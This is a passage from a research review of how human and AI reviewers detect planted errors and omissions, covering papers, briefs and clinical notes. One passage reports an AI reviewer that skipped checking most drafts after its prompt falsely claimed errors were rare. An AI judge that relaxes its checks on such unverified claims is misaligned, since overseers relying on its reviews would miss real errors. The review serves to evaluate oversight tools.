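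A change of threshold can produce this effect. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who wants to give as many correct verdicts as possible, the best threshold gives a recall of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% if half of all documents contain an error. If a tenth do, recall at the best threshold falls to 46% and the false-alarm rate to 2%. The reviewer flags fewer documents because most suspicions are unfounded. An employer can counter this by penalizing misses more heavily. If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold at 10% prevalence is the same as it was at 50%.

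People may also search less thoroughly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models someone who checks drafts written by an AI system and weighs the time spent checking against the cost of a missed error. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it escapes. Checking pays only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that level, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate q, and recall works out at

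1 − 0.0085/q.

Recall is 97% if 30% of drafts contain an error, 92% if 10% do, and 58% if 2% do, even though the errors are equally hard to find in all three cases. Real people don't calculate this precisely, but the example shows how a test in which 30% of drafts are faulty could overstate recall in a job where 2% are.

Permanently mixing planted items into the work also affects how people search for real ones. An experienced Space Warps volunteer saw a simulated lens in about one of every 20 images, but a real lens in only about one of every 5,000. If volunteers couldn't tell which lenses were simulated, they searched every image with the same expectations, so the simulated lenses should have raised recall on real ones too. Recall measured on planted items is misleading only if someone applies it to a stream without them, or if workers can recognise them and relax on everything else.

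A higher rate of planted items can also cause more false alarms. Marshall and colleagues worried that volunteers would come to expect lenses everywhere, so the website showed the current share of simulated lenses and reminded people that real ones were rare.

A manager who wants to measure recall without this boost has to keep planted items rare, which means more reviewing. If 1% of documents contain a planted error, people must review 10,000 documents to measure recall on 100 planted errors.

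### An AI reviewer told how often drafts are wrong

An AI judge that reads each document in a fresh session can't learn from experience how common errors are, but the prompt can include that information. In October 2026, Lijo, an independent researcher, tested the effect of including it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or one with two digits swapped. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so it could check a whole brief with nine lookups.

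In one test, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 faulty drafts at each level.

| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

A single random lookup would have exposed the error 15% of the time, so the reviewer was fairly good at guessing where to look. It most easily caught errors where one company's figure replaced another's, because the same number then appeared twice in the brief. With 25 drafts per level, the gap between one lookup and three could be chance. But recall clearly depends on how much checking the operator allows, so a test with planted errors should use the same limit as the real work.

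In a separate test, the reviewer chose how many lookups to make after learning what share of drafts contained an error. According to the prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 600, which makes a full check worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The reviewer made no lookups in three quarters of the reviews at 2%, checked every line in just over half at 5%, and checked every line in all of them at 10% and above. Hardly any review covered only part of a draft. This test can't show how recall changes when errors are rare, because none of the drafts at 2% contained an error and only one at 5% did.

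Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 12 of them faulty, and told it that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups on 29 of the 40 and missed nine of the 12 errors. When told the true figure, it caught all 12. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified helped little, if at all. The reviewer still missed seven errors, and in 26 of the 40 reviews it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

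The reviewer missed all these errors because it didn't look up the lines that exposed them. Whenever it did look up such a line, it corrected the error. A reviewer that would check almost nothing in real use could therefore achieve perfect recall on a planted test if it reads in the prompt that there are many errors.

The experiment tested one model, whose prompt stated the costs, and provides no direct evidence about people. Lijo had also planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the model that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs.

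## What AI judges miss among inserted errors

Researchers planted errors to test automatic graders before language models were used as graders. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) made simple changes to texts and found that standard metrics' scores often differed from human judgments of how much worse the changed texts were. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) examined language models as evaluators, and later work cites it for the finding that AI judges often overlook fine-grained errors.

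Some older metrics with this weakness are still in use. *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to insert several factual errors into CT scan reports, and BERTScore-F1, a widely used metric, fell by only about 2%. BERTScore-F1 measures how similar a report is to a reference, and a report that puts a growth in the wrong lung has nearly the same wording as the correct one.

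### Four tests on scientific papers

AI judges should do better because they can check whether a text makes sense. Four recent experiments measured how many planted errors AI judges catch in scientific papers.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) started with 623 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference. A language model listed each paper's main claims and, for each claim, rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held up. Filtering left 713 altered papers, each with one planted error. The AI reviewers read each paper as a PDF and flagged up to ten passages as containing errors, most serious first. An error counted as found if a flagged passage matched one affected by the error. This measures whether a reviewer pointed to the right place, but not whether it understood what was wrong there.

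*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers posted online in April and July 2026. The team made three faulty copies of each paper. Each copy had a misused citation, a numerical error, a mathematical error and a general error, such as a contradiction between two sections. Each error could be subtle, clear or blatant. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in total instead of 360. The team tested twelve systems, including its own, Skepthical, and also gave them an unaltered copy of each paper to check for false alarms.

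*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. Its planted errors were altered formulas, false claims, faulty reasoning, and mistakes in the design or analysis of experiments. The last study, by Litvak, used 100 errors in ten psychology papers.

| Test | Planted errors | Best reviewer | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
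| Xi and colleagues | 713 in machine-learning papers | GPT 5 | 39% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Four types in papers from eight fields | OpenAIReview, running GPT-5.5 | 72% |
| Litvak | 100 in psychology papers | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 in astrophysics papers | Skepthical | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 in machine-learning papers | GPT-5.5 | 81% |

GPT 5 and the other models in the first row date from 2025. The remaining rows cover models available by mid-2026, and newer models may do better.

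### How the choice of errors affects recall

Three of the figures in the table are close to 71%, and Litvak describes Nguyen and colleagues' result as very similar to his own. The similarity is mostly a coincidence, because the tests used different errors, papers and scoring rules, and changing any of these would have changed the result.

Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models caught nearly all of them. He replaced it over several rounds with harder errors, many of which he made by deleting text.

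Xi and colleagues built this kind of selection into their method. They discarded an error if the model that wrote it judged it too easy, or if a fresh copy of that model could find it. Only 7% of GPT 5's errors and 39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were kept. GPT 5's 39% recall was therefore measured only on the hard errors that remained, and its recall on all the errors it wrote would have been much higher.

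The filter also affects comparisons. All five models in the test found a smaller share of the errors written by GPT 5 than of those written by Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, found 16% of GPT 5's and 25% of Gemini's. GPT 5 may write subtler errors, or it may have been better at removing the easy ones. Either way, recall of 39% in 2025 and about 71% in 2026 doesn't show that AI reviewers became nearly twice as good at finding errors in a year. Comparisons between reviewers, or between kinds of error, are more reliable within the same test.

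### Differences between models and prompts

Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. The spread on machine-learning papers was similar, at about 50 percentage points. Gemini had inserted the errors in the machine-learning papers but caught only 11% of them when reviewing with this prompt.

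The researchers then tried two longer prompts. One used 471 words to ask for checks of citations, numbers, mathematics and internal consistency, with a brief example of each. The other contained Skepthical's full instructions, at 5,946 words. Each cell below gives recall on astrophysics papers, then recall on machine-learning papers. Claude Code, a coding agent, ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could use tools.

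| Reviewer | One sentence | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% / 64% | 69% / 76% | 61% / 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% / 44% | 53% / 66% | 53% / 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% / 11% | 21% / 49% | 37% / 51% |
| Claude Code | 29% / 34% | 53% / 67% | 61% / 73% |

Claude and Gemini were therefore capable of finding many of the errors they missed with the short prompt. An earlier study by Liu and Shah, which Xi and colleagues cite, similarly found that GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to review a paper but did better when asked specifically for errors.

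The 471-word prompt was enough to get most of the improvement, but it named the same four kinds of error that the experimenters had planted. Someone reviewing a real paper doesn't know which kinds it contains, and a prompt that names four may not help find other kinds.

It also produced more false alarms in astrophysics. On the unaltered papers, between 17% and 27% of the three models' complaints were clearly false, compared with between 1% and 9% for the one-sentence prompt and between 3% and 6% for the longest prompt. On machine-learning papers, the rates were between 11% and 23% for both of the longer prompts.

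Zubeldia and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of complaints that are false, which is closer to one minus precision than to the false-alarm rate. It can be low even when a reviewer complains about every clean paper. Skepthical raised 106 complaints about the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and the panel of language models that checked them judged only three clearly false. Most of the rest were presumably real flaws, though the panel left some undecided and its members agreed with one another only moderately.

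### Reviewers that list more problems

Models differ in how many inserted errors they catch partly because some flag more passages. In the *FLAWS* test, models could return up to ten passages per paper. GPT 5 typically returned nine and caught 39% of the errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro typically returned four and caught 20%. When Xi and colleagues counted only the first three passages from each model, the scores fell to 19% and 16%. GPT 5 was slightly better at ranking likely errors, but most of its lead came from reporting more lower-ranked passages.

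Litvak's results show a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors, while a commercial tool called Reviewer3 made 125 comments and caught 30. In signal detection terms, Reviewer3 may just have a higher threshold for commenting. Litvak didn't check whether the comments were correct, so we can't tell from his data.

Two cheaper models in Nguyen and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, caught 56% and 53% of the planted errors when they ran inside OpenAIReview. On a separate set of papers, DeepSeek made about 13 comments per paper and Grok only about five. Grok seems to have found errors almost as well with far fewer comments, leaving authors much less to read.

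Extra reasoning had no consistent effect in Litvak's test. With higher reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 went from 66 errors to 71, while the older GPT-5.4 went from 60 to 56. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Training on reviews didn't produce good error detectors either. Zubeldia and colleagues tested two small open models that others had fine-tuned on review data, mostly from machine learning. Both caught less than 3% of the errors, even in machine-learning papers. One of them, OpenReviewer-8B, was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. The *BMJ* experiments showed that human reviewers rarely list every error in a paper, so a model that imitates them well may not check for errors at all.

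### What tools and retrieval add

OpenAIReview, an open-source system from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, splits a paper into passages and checks each one against its neighbours and a running summary of the paper's definitions, equations and claims. Compared with a single prompt, this raised recall in Nguyen and colleagues' test from 60% to 72% for GPT-5.5 and from 31% to 56% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The largest gains were on errors in the prose. Recall on faulty reasoning rose from 37% to 68%, while recall on altered formulas rose less. A reader can often spot a broken formula from the surrounding lines, but may need to remember something from much earlier in the paper to see that an argument doesn't follow.

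A more elaborate system can do worse than a single prompt. Another open-source reviewer, coarse, sends the sections of a paper to separate agents, then merges and filters their comments in an editing step. Nguyen and colleagues ran it with four cheaper models. It caught between 12% and 21% of the errors, and each model did better with a single prompt. The editing step may have thrown away correct comments, as ProReviewer sometimes did.

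Zubeldia and colleagues isolated the effect of tools by running Claude Opus 4.7 both on its own and inside Claude Code with the same prompts. Claude Code could run Python, use algebra software and download papers. With the longest prompt, it wrote and ran 21 multi-line scripts on the astrophysics papers. It caught 91% of the numerical errors, compared with 79% for the model alone, and 71% of the mathematical errors, compared with 55%. The tools made no clear difference on machine-learning papers, which contain fewer numbers and equations to check.

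With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code had the same tools but wrote no scripts. It caught significantly fewer errors in both fields than the model did on its own. A judge's access to a tool is therefore weak evidence of its recall unless someone has checked that the judge uses it.

Citation errors are the clearest example. A reviewer must know or read the cited paper to see that an author has misquoted it. Skepthical always retrieves the papers cited for the claims it selects. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code never downloaded the cited papers, although it could have.

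On machine-learning papers this advantage disappeared. Skepthical caught 53% of the citation errors, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each caught 58% without opening any cited paper. One reason is that anyone who knew the field could recognise 14 of the 45 errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. But this difference explains only about a quarter of the models' improvement over astrophysics. They also did better on errors that seemed to require reading the source, probably because they had learned more of the machine-learning literature in training. A judge's recall on citation errors in one field is therefore a poor guide to its recall in another.

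Even with retrieval, Skepthical missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics. Its citation checker failed mainly because it didn't select the affected claim. Lijo's reviewer failed in the same way when it didn't look up the incorrect line.

Skepthical's overall lead is also less impressive than it looks in the table of best results. Skepthical caught 71% of the astrophysics errors and 77% of the machine-learning errors, while GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt caught 69% and 76%. These differences could be due to chance. Skepthical cost $2.41 per paper, and a single model call cost about $0.50. But Skepthical produced far fewer false complaints and caught significantly more citation and general errors in astrophysics.

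### Error type and subtlety

Zubeldia and colleagues averaged recall over the systems that caught more than a handful of errors. The three figures in each cell are for subtle, clear and blatant errors.

| Error type | Astrophysics papers | Machine-learning papers |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9%, 13%, 24% | 22%, 31%, 52% |
| Numbers | 54%, 59%, 72% | 57%, 70%, 71% |
| Mathematics | 47%, 40%, 59% | 55%, 59%, 64% |
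| General | 54%, 41%, 69% | 71%, 45%, 81% |

In astrophysics, the type of error affected detection more than how blatant it was. The systems caught 54% of subtle numerical errors, such as an upper limit given as 0.35 in the abstract and 0.34 in the body, but only 24% of blatant citation errors, some of which reversed the cited paper's conclusion. A reader can find the numerical errors by comparing two parts of the paper, but may have to read the cited paper to find the citation errors. The researchers graded severity separately within each type, so "blatant" doesn't mean equally visible across types, but the gap in detection rates is too large for that to matter much.

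Among the general errors, some serious ones were harder to spot than trivial ones. The subtle errors included typos, such as "affect" for "effect", which are trivial and easy to spot. The clear errors included invented evidence, such as a remark that the authors' "preliminary checks" had shown a problem, when the paper reported no such checks. Invented evidence is more serious but harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice that the rest of the paper doesn't mention it.

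The other errors in a copy made little difference to whether a judge caught a given error. Recall was 47% when the worst of the other three errors was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant, and these differences could be chance. Within a paper, catching one error barely predicted catching another. These results are somewhat reassuring for tests that plant several errors in each document, but every faulty copy had four errors, so the experiment didn't test whether recall would differ with only one.

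### Judges that receive hints

A judge may miss an error because it cannot recognise the problem or because it did not look for it. In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2026) tried to fix such misses at IBM, where AI judges check computer-written programs in COBOL, an old language that many business systems still use.

Experts first studied the errors that two of IBM's judges missed in 100 faulty programs. Common ones included failing to check whether an operation had succeeded and using a file before opening it. The team used these examples to build a simple checker that searches for more than 30 known problems by matching patterns in the code. They then generated 100 new programs with planted errors and ran four judges with and without the checker's findings in the prompt.

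Without hints, the judges caught 45% to 63% of the errors. With hints, they caught 48% to 74%, depending on the judge and how the prompt presented the hints. Most of the improvement came from errors that the checker had found and the judge had missed without hints. The two best judges, DeepSeek-v3 and gpt-oss-120b, confirmed more than 90% of the errors they received as hints. All four judges use old models, which makes the size of the effect more out of date than the method.

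This suggests that the judges could recognise many of these errors once they knew where to look. But a judge may also repeat a hint without checking it. An experimenter could test for this by mixing in false hints, such as a warning that a file is never opened when the program opens it correctly. A judge that confirms 90% of true hints and 80% of false ones is mostly agreeing with hints whether or not they are true.

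The percentages also aren't recall on the planted errors, because Fandina and colleagues divided by the number of errors that the checker or the unaided judge had found. They didn't have a complete count of the errors in each program. Suppose a program contains ten errors, and the judge and the checker each find four, with two found by both. Their method would count six errors and score the judge at 67%, when its true recall is 40%. The researchers had planted the errors themselves, so they could have avoided this problem by keeping a full record.

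Fandina and colleagues suggest that hints also distract judges from other errors. With hints, the judges repeated only 45% to 70% of the problems they had raised without hints. Some of the difference could be ordinary variation, since a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Running the judges twice without hints would have shown how much.

### What pooling several judges shows

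If judges miss different errors, combining their comments should catch more. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAIReview missed 28% of the errors. Adding the comments of five other models running in the same system cut this to 17%.

That is a useful gain, but much smaller than it would be if the models made their mistakes independently. In that case, multiplying their miss rates shows that all six would miss less than 1% of the errors. The other five models caught only about four in ten of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed. Some of the rest may be hard for any reader to catch, and some may be edits that didn't create an error.

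Judges that work differently may share fewer misses. On the astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues compared which errors each pair of systems caught. The correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 1 would mean that both caught exactly the same errors. The correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code with the longest prompt was only 0.27 overall and about 0.04 for citation errors. If we treat their citation misses as independent, the two systems together would catch about 61% of the citation errors, compared with 47% for Skepthical alone. Running both would therefore help most with citation errors, the type that is hardest for judges to catch.

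The simplest kind of pooling, running the same model again, helps only with random misses, and the evidence on how common those are is mixed. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and found that repeating a model caught no additional errors, though he didn't vary the settings that control how much its answers differ. In the *FLAWS* test, by contrast, GPT 5 found 31% of the errors it had written, even though a fresh copy of GPT 5 had found none of them during filtering. Xi and colleagues used a more lenient matching rule in the final test, and a PDF instead of the source file, so some of the 31% isn't due to the second attempt. Still, the result suggests that one failed attempt isn't enough to call something a blind spot.

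Pooling also combines the judges' false alarms. The eleven systems in Litvak's results made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many must be duplicates, but an author would still have a lot to read. Pooling also accumulates the matcher's mistakes. If each system has a 3% chance of being wrongly credited with finding an error it missed, an error that all eleven missed has a 28% chance of counting as found.

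Together, Litvak's systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, including 22 of the 29 that the best one had missed. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, caught only 57 errors but was one of the most useful additions because it contributed more unique catches than any other system. It was strong on study design and statistics and weak on causal claims and incomplete reporting. A team choosing a second judge should therefore consider which errors it catches that the first one misses, as well as its overall recall.

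The seven remaining errors were all omissions. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, so even one such miss among the 100 errors would have been surprising. From one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about pre-registration (publishing a study's plan before collecting data) and the assurance that the paper reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. No system flagged either omission.

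Without these statements, it is harder to rule out that researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, though a paper that lacks them isn't necessarily wrong. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statements. Litvak didn't check all 100 errors by hand.

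## Why AI judges miss omissions

A reviewer had to know what a psychology paper should contain to notice the omissions that all of Litvak's AI reviewers missed. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) set a much easier task by giving models both the complete text and the shortened one. In the poetry version, the prompt described a student reciting a poem from memory, and models had to identify the lines the student had missed. In the other versions, models looked for numbers missing from a sequence or lines missing from a proposed change to code.

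The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines or numbers in each text. A short computer program could find them all, but none of the 14 models came close. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71%. (F1 combines recall and precision, and reaches 100% only when both do.)

Three of the models also did the opposite task, in which the researchers added lines instead of deleting them. In a third test, the researchers deleted lines and put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. The table gives F1 scores.

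| Model | Text | Lines added | Lines deleted | Lines deleted, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Poems | 99.5% | 73.5% | 87.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Code changes | 97.1% | 35.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Poems | 99.5% | 30.2% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Code changes | 92.1% | 31.3% | 46.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Poems | 99.5% | 32.8% | 60.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Code changes | 86.2% | 29.0% | 46.8% |

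On average, the models scored 57 points lower on deleted lines than on added ones. Some of this gap arises because the added lines were about Harry Potter and the prompt told the models so. A model can pick such a line out of a poem without looking at the original, but it has to compare the two texts to find a deleted line. Adding lines from another poem by the same writer would have made the comparison fairer.

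### The explanation from attention

Language models process text using attention. At each step, the model compares a "query" with a "key" for every earlier piece of text and draws mostly on the pieces whose keys match best. A deleted line has no key in the shortened text, which Fu and colleagues suggest is why models miss it. They added the markers to test this idea. Across all three kinds of text, the markers raised the three models' average F1 from 48% to 66%.

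This result fits the explanation, but it also fits others. A marker shows how many lines are missing and where, which would help a person too. Even with markers, the models did far worse at finding missing lines of code than they had at finding added lines. The researchers didn't examine attention inside the models, and they describe their explanation as an initial hypothesis.

The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. A test that deletes many passages from each document could therefore overstate how often a model would detect a single omission. Letting Gemini and Claude reason before answering raised their averages by only 8 and 3 points, respectively. Reasoning models often wrote several times as much text as the document contained, perhaps because they were reconstructing it.

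All 14 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. Fu and colleagues warn that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can handle omissions in general, because their test covers only word-for-word deletions.

### Deleting facts from clinical notes

A judge can't compare a clinical note with a transcript line by line, because the note summarises the conversation in different words. Fox and colleagues tested judges on this harder task in the same study that found so many facts missing from clinicians' own notes. Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI systems. One of the judges tested is Composo's own, and the team recommends a fix that it designed itself. The team has published its prompts and benchmark data, so others can check most of the results.

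The clinicians' notes were incomplete, so the team had a language model repair them using the transcript and the list of facts extracted from it. Each repaired note became the clean twin. Of the 98 repaired notes, 17 still failed the strictest check. The team kept these notes and recorded the failures.

A model then found every place where the clean note stated each fact. Of 1,791 facts, 574 (32%) appeared more than once. A drug allergy, for example, might appear in the patient's history and again in the plan, as the reason for choosing a different antibiotic. To remove such a fact, the team had to delete every mention and still leave a note that read naturally.

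A panel of language models from different developers approved only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely from a note. Most of the others failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. When the team left a trace of the fact on purpose, 114 of 151 attempts passed. The team discarded the failures, so the remaining complete removals probably overrepresent facts that are easy to cut, such as those stated only once.

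Adding pairs from an earlier version of the benchmark brought the total to 293 notes with one omission, 202 with one commission, and 112 clean twins. The omitted fact was completely gone from 150 of the 293 notes, partly present in 86, and still stated in full elsewhere in 57. All the commissions came from the earlier version, so the two classes differ in how the team built them. But the gap between them widened slightly when the team counted only the newer omissions.

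### More flags without better detection

Fox and colleagues made eight judges from one GPT-family model by varying the question, the answer format and the number of answers. They asked each judge either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note was missing anything important. Each judge answered either yes or no or with a score from 0 to 10. It did this either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined. The table shows the four judges that answered once.

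| Question | Answer | Paired discrimination, commissions | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported? | Yes or no | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Supported and complete? | Yes or no | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Supported? | Score | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Supported and complete? | Score | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |

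Across all eight judges, paired discrimination was between 0.79 and 0.94 on commissions and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, where 0.5 is chance.

The first two rows show that a detection rate can mislead by itself. Asking about completeness raises detection from 9.6% to 40.3%, but it also raises the share of clean notes flagged from 8.9% to 31.8%. As a result, d′, the signal detection measure of sensitivity, rises only from 0.04 to 0.23. At the first judge's false alarm rate of 8.9%, the second judge would have flagged only about 13% of the notes with omissions. The second judge's sensitivity could also be due to chance, because its flag rates for notes with omissions and clean notes differ by only 1.2 standard errors when the team takes the majority verdict of three runs on each note.

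The researchers saw the same shift on texts with no omissions. They used MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which physicians have labelled single wrong statements. Adding the request to check completeness raised detection from 88% to 97%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 53% to 73%. The AUC barely changed, so the judge had become more likely to flag any text but hardly better at distinguishing texts with errors from those without.

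### Attempts to improve the judge

Three changes each raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average: asking about completeness, asking for a score, and asking eight times. The judge that combined all three reached 0.63. When it judged notes one at a time, it flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

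Composo instructs its judge that omissions are not errors. Deleting this instruction did not help, but replacing it with a request to report omissions raised detection from 16% to 26%, while false alarms stayed at 12%. Paired discrimination on omissions was still only 0.56, compared with 0.89 on commissions for the original version.

The team also tried GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. GEPA runs a prompt on examples, has a language model review the errors and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the rewrites that score better. In the main trial, GEPA used 45 consultations to improve the prompts and 20 more to decide which rewrites to keep. The team then tested the winning prompts on another 47. One raised paired discrimination by 0.052 on the 20 consultations but lowered it by 0.023 on the final 47. Another raised it by 0.004 on the final 47. The 0.052 gain was not statistically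 significant, so GEPA probably selected a prompt that had scored well by chance.

In these experiments, the judge could not reason before answering, and its answer was limited to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. In an earlier trial, GEPA had produced a prompt with instructions to list the transcript's facts and check each one against the note, which is hard to do within that limit. A large reasoning budget raised that prompt's score from 0.55 to 0.67 on the 47 held-out consultations. It raised a plain prompt's score almost as much, from 0.57 to 0.67, but hardly helped a hand-written prompt with eight worked examples. Reasoning also improved results on commissions, so the gap between omissions and commissions did not close.

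### Checking the facts one at a time

Fox and colleagues got better results by asking the judge about particular facts instead of asking openly what was missing. In their pipeline, a model first lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The judge then decides whether the note contains each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. It flagged 72 of the 293 notes with an omission (24.6%) and 3 of the 112 clean ones (2.7%).

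The other method uses a single call with GEPA's list-and-check prompt and a large reasoning budget. It gave nearly all clean notes 10 out of 10, so the team counted any lower score as a flag. By majority vote over three runs, it flagged 108 of the notes with an omission (36.9%) and 7 of the clean notes (6.2%).

The team chose both flagging rules after looking at results from the held-out consultations. Detection held up on the wider set of notes, but the single call's false-alarm rate rose from 2.1% to 6.2%. Its rule depends on clean notes getting a perfect score, so anyone using it would have to check that their own clean notes get one.

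Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes, 200 of them with an omission like those in the benchmark. Both the pipeline and the single call would miss most of the omissions. The pipeline would flag about 49 of the 200, along with 22 complete notes. The single call would flag about 74, along with 50 complete notes. The pipeline costs about 45 cents per note and the single call about 5 cents, but the pipeline identifies the missing fact, while the single call gives only a low score.

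How the pipeline combines its verdicts strongly affects how many omissions it catches. With about 38 facts on the list, one missing fact barely changes the share that a note covers. Clean notes covered 95.3% on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. On the held-out consultations, flagging notes with low coverage caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging notes missing any critical fact caught 20.6% with the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

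### Why checking each fact helps

If judges miss omissions because they have nothing to look for, giving them a list of facts should help a lot. The researchers tested this on the 131 omissions in the held-out consultations.

| What the judge did | Paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| Scored the whole note | 0.57 |
| Scored the whole note with a list of facts | 0.63 |
| Scored the whole note after reasoning | 0.67 |
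| Scored the whole note with a list, after reasoning | 0.70 |
| Gave a separate verdict on each fact in a list | 0.79 |

The list alone accounts for only about a third of the improvement from 0.57 to 0.79. The rest came when the judge also gave a separate verdict on each fact. A judge that gives one score can detect an omission without lowering the score. Even with the list, the judge used only four different scores for 198 notes.

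Judgements of importance may also explain some of the other misses. The best of the eight original judges had a paired discrimination of 0.68 on critical omissions, 0.59 on those that only made the note less complete, and 0.57 on trivial ones. But 0.68 is still low for critical facts such as allergies, so importance can't be the whole explanation.

One recipe reversed the usual pattern by doing better on omissions than on commissions, with paired discrimination of 0.81 and 0.71 respectively. It follows the approach of RAGAS, an open-source evaluation library, by listing about 62 facts from the transcript and checking whether the note contains each one. It was useless as a detector because it flagged 99% of the clean notes for leaving out some fact. The reversal makes sense, since adding a false statement to a note needn't reduce the number of transcript facts it contains. The pipeline's coverage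 score has the same weakness, so anyone using it would need a second judge to look for false statements.

This suggests that what a judge misses depends largely on which text it works through. A judge will find commissions if it looks for support in the transcript for each of the note's statements, and omissions if it looks in the note for each of the transcript's facts. The same should be true of people, so we can't tell from these results whether attention is the cause. We can't tell from the study of physicians checking AI-drafted replies either, because it had too few faulty drafts.

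### Facts that appear twice

Neither method could find omissions where the note still stated the fact somewhere else. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 omissions, and the single call flagged four (7%), which is about its false-alarm rate. The single call flagged 53% of omissions that removed the fact completely and 28% of those that left a fragment. Without the 57 restated facts, the pipeline would have detected about 31% of omissions and the single call about 44%.

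It is debatable whether these cases should count as omissions. If a note's assessment still mentions an examination finding, a judge that checks whether the note contains it should answer yes. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of the 61 such pairs they built, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A doctor who looked only at the examination section would miss the finding, but one who read the whole note would see it. In 37 of the 61 pairs, the fact was still in the assessment and plan, which most readers would check.

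Whether the judge is wrong to accept these notes therefore depends on its job. It is right if the job is to make sure that no information is lost, but it should flag them if each section has to be complete. To check for completeness, the team suggests checking coverage section by section, but it hasn't tested this.

### Is the repair circular?

The pipeline finds omissions in much the same way as the team created them. Both processes start by listing the facts in the transcript, and they use some of the same models. The pipeline might therefore do well because its method matches the benchmark's, and do much worse on omissions that someone else identified.

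Fox and colleagues reply first that the RAGAS-style recipe did equally well on omissions, scoring 0.80 on the held-out pairs compared with 0.79 for the simpler version of the pipeline. The recipe uses different prompts, and a different model extracts its facts, so shared prompts or models are unlikely to explain the result. But the recipe also lists facts from the transcript, so its score doesn't show that the benchmark is fair to methods that don't.

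They also cite the test on scripted consultations, where their extraction step recovered nearly every fact that people had listed. The fact lists are evidently good, but the test doesn't show whether a clinician would fault a note for leaving out one of those facts.

A physician read ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which. The physician agreed with the pipeline every time. This is encouraging, but ten cases are consistent with a true rate as low as 72%, and the physician was an author who had helped design the study's methods. When the same physician graded ten facts that the pipeline had labeled critical, they agreed on only one at first. After reviewing the cases with more context, they agreed on six, and they considered all ten clinically important.

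None of these replies fully answers the objection. A better test would have outside clinicians find omissions in notes without a list of facts, then count how many of those omissions the pipeline also finds. The researchers call the lack of independent omission labels the main open question about their results. The thresholds also did not carry over to real notes from commercial products.

### A different model

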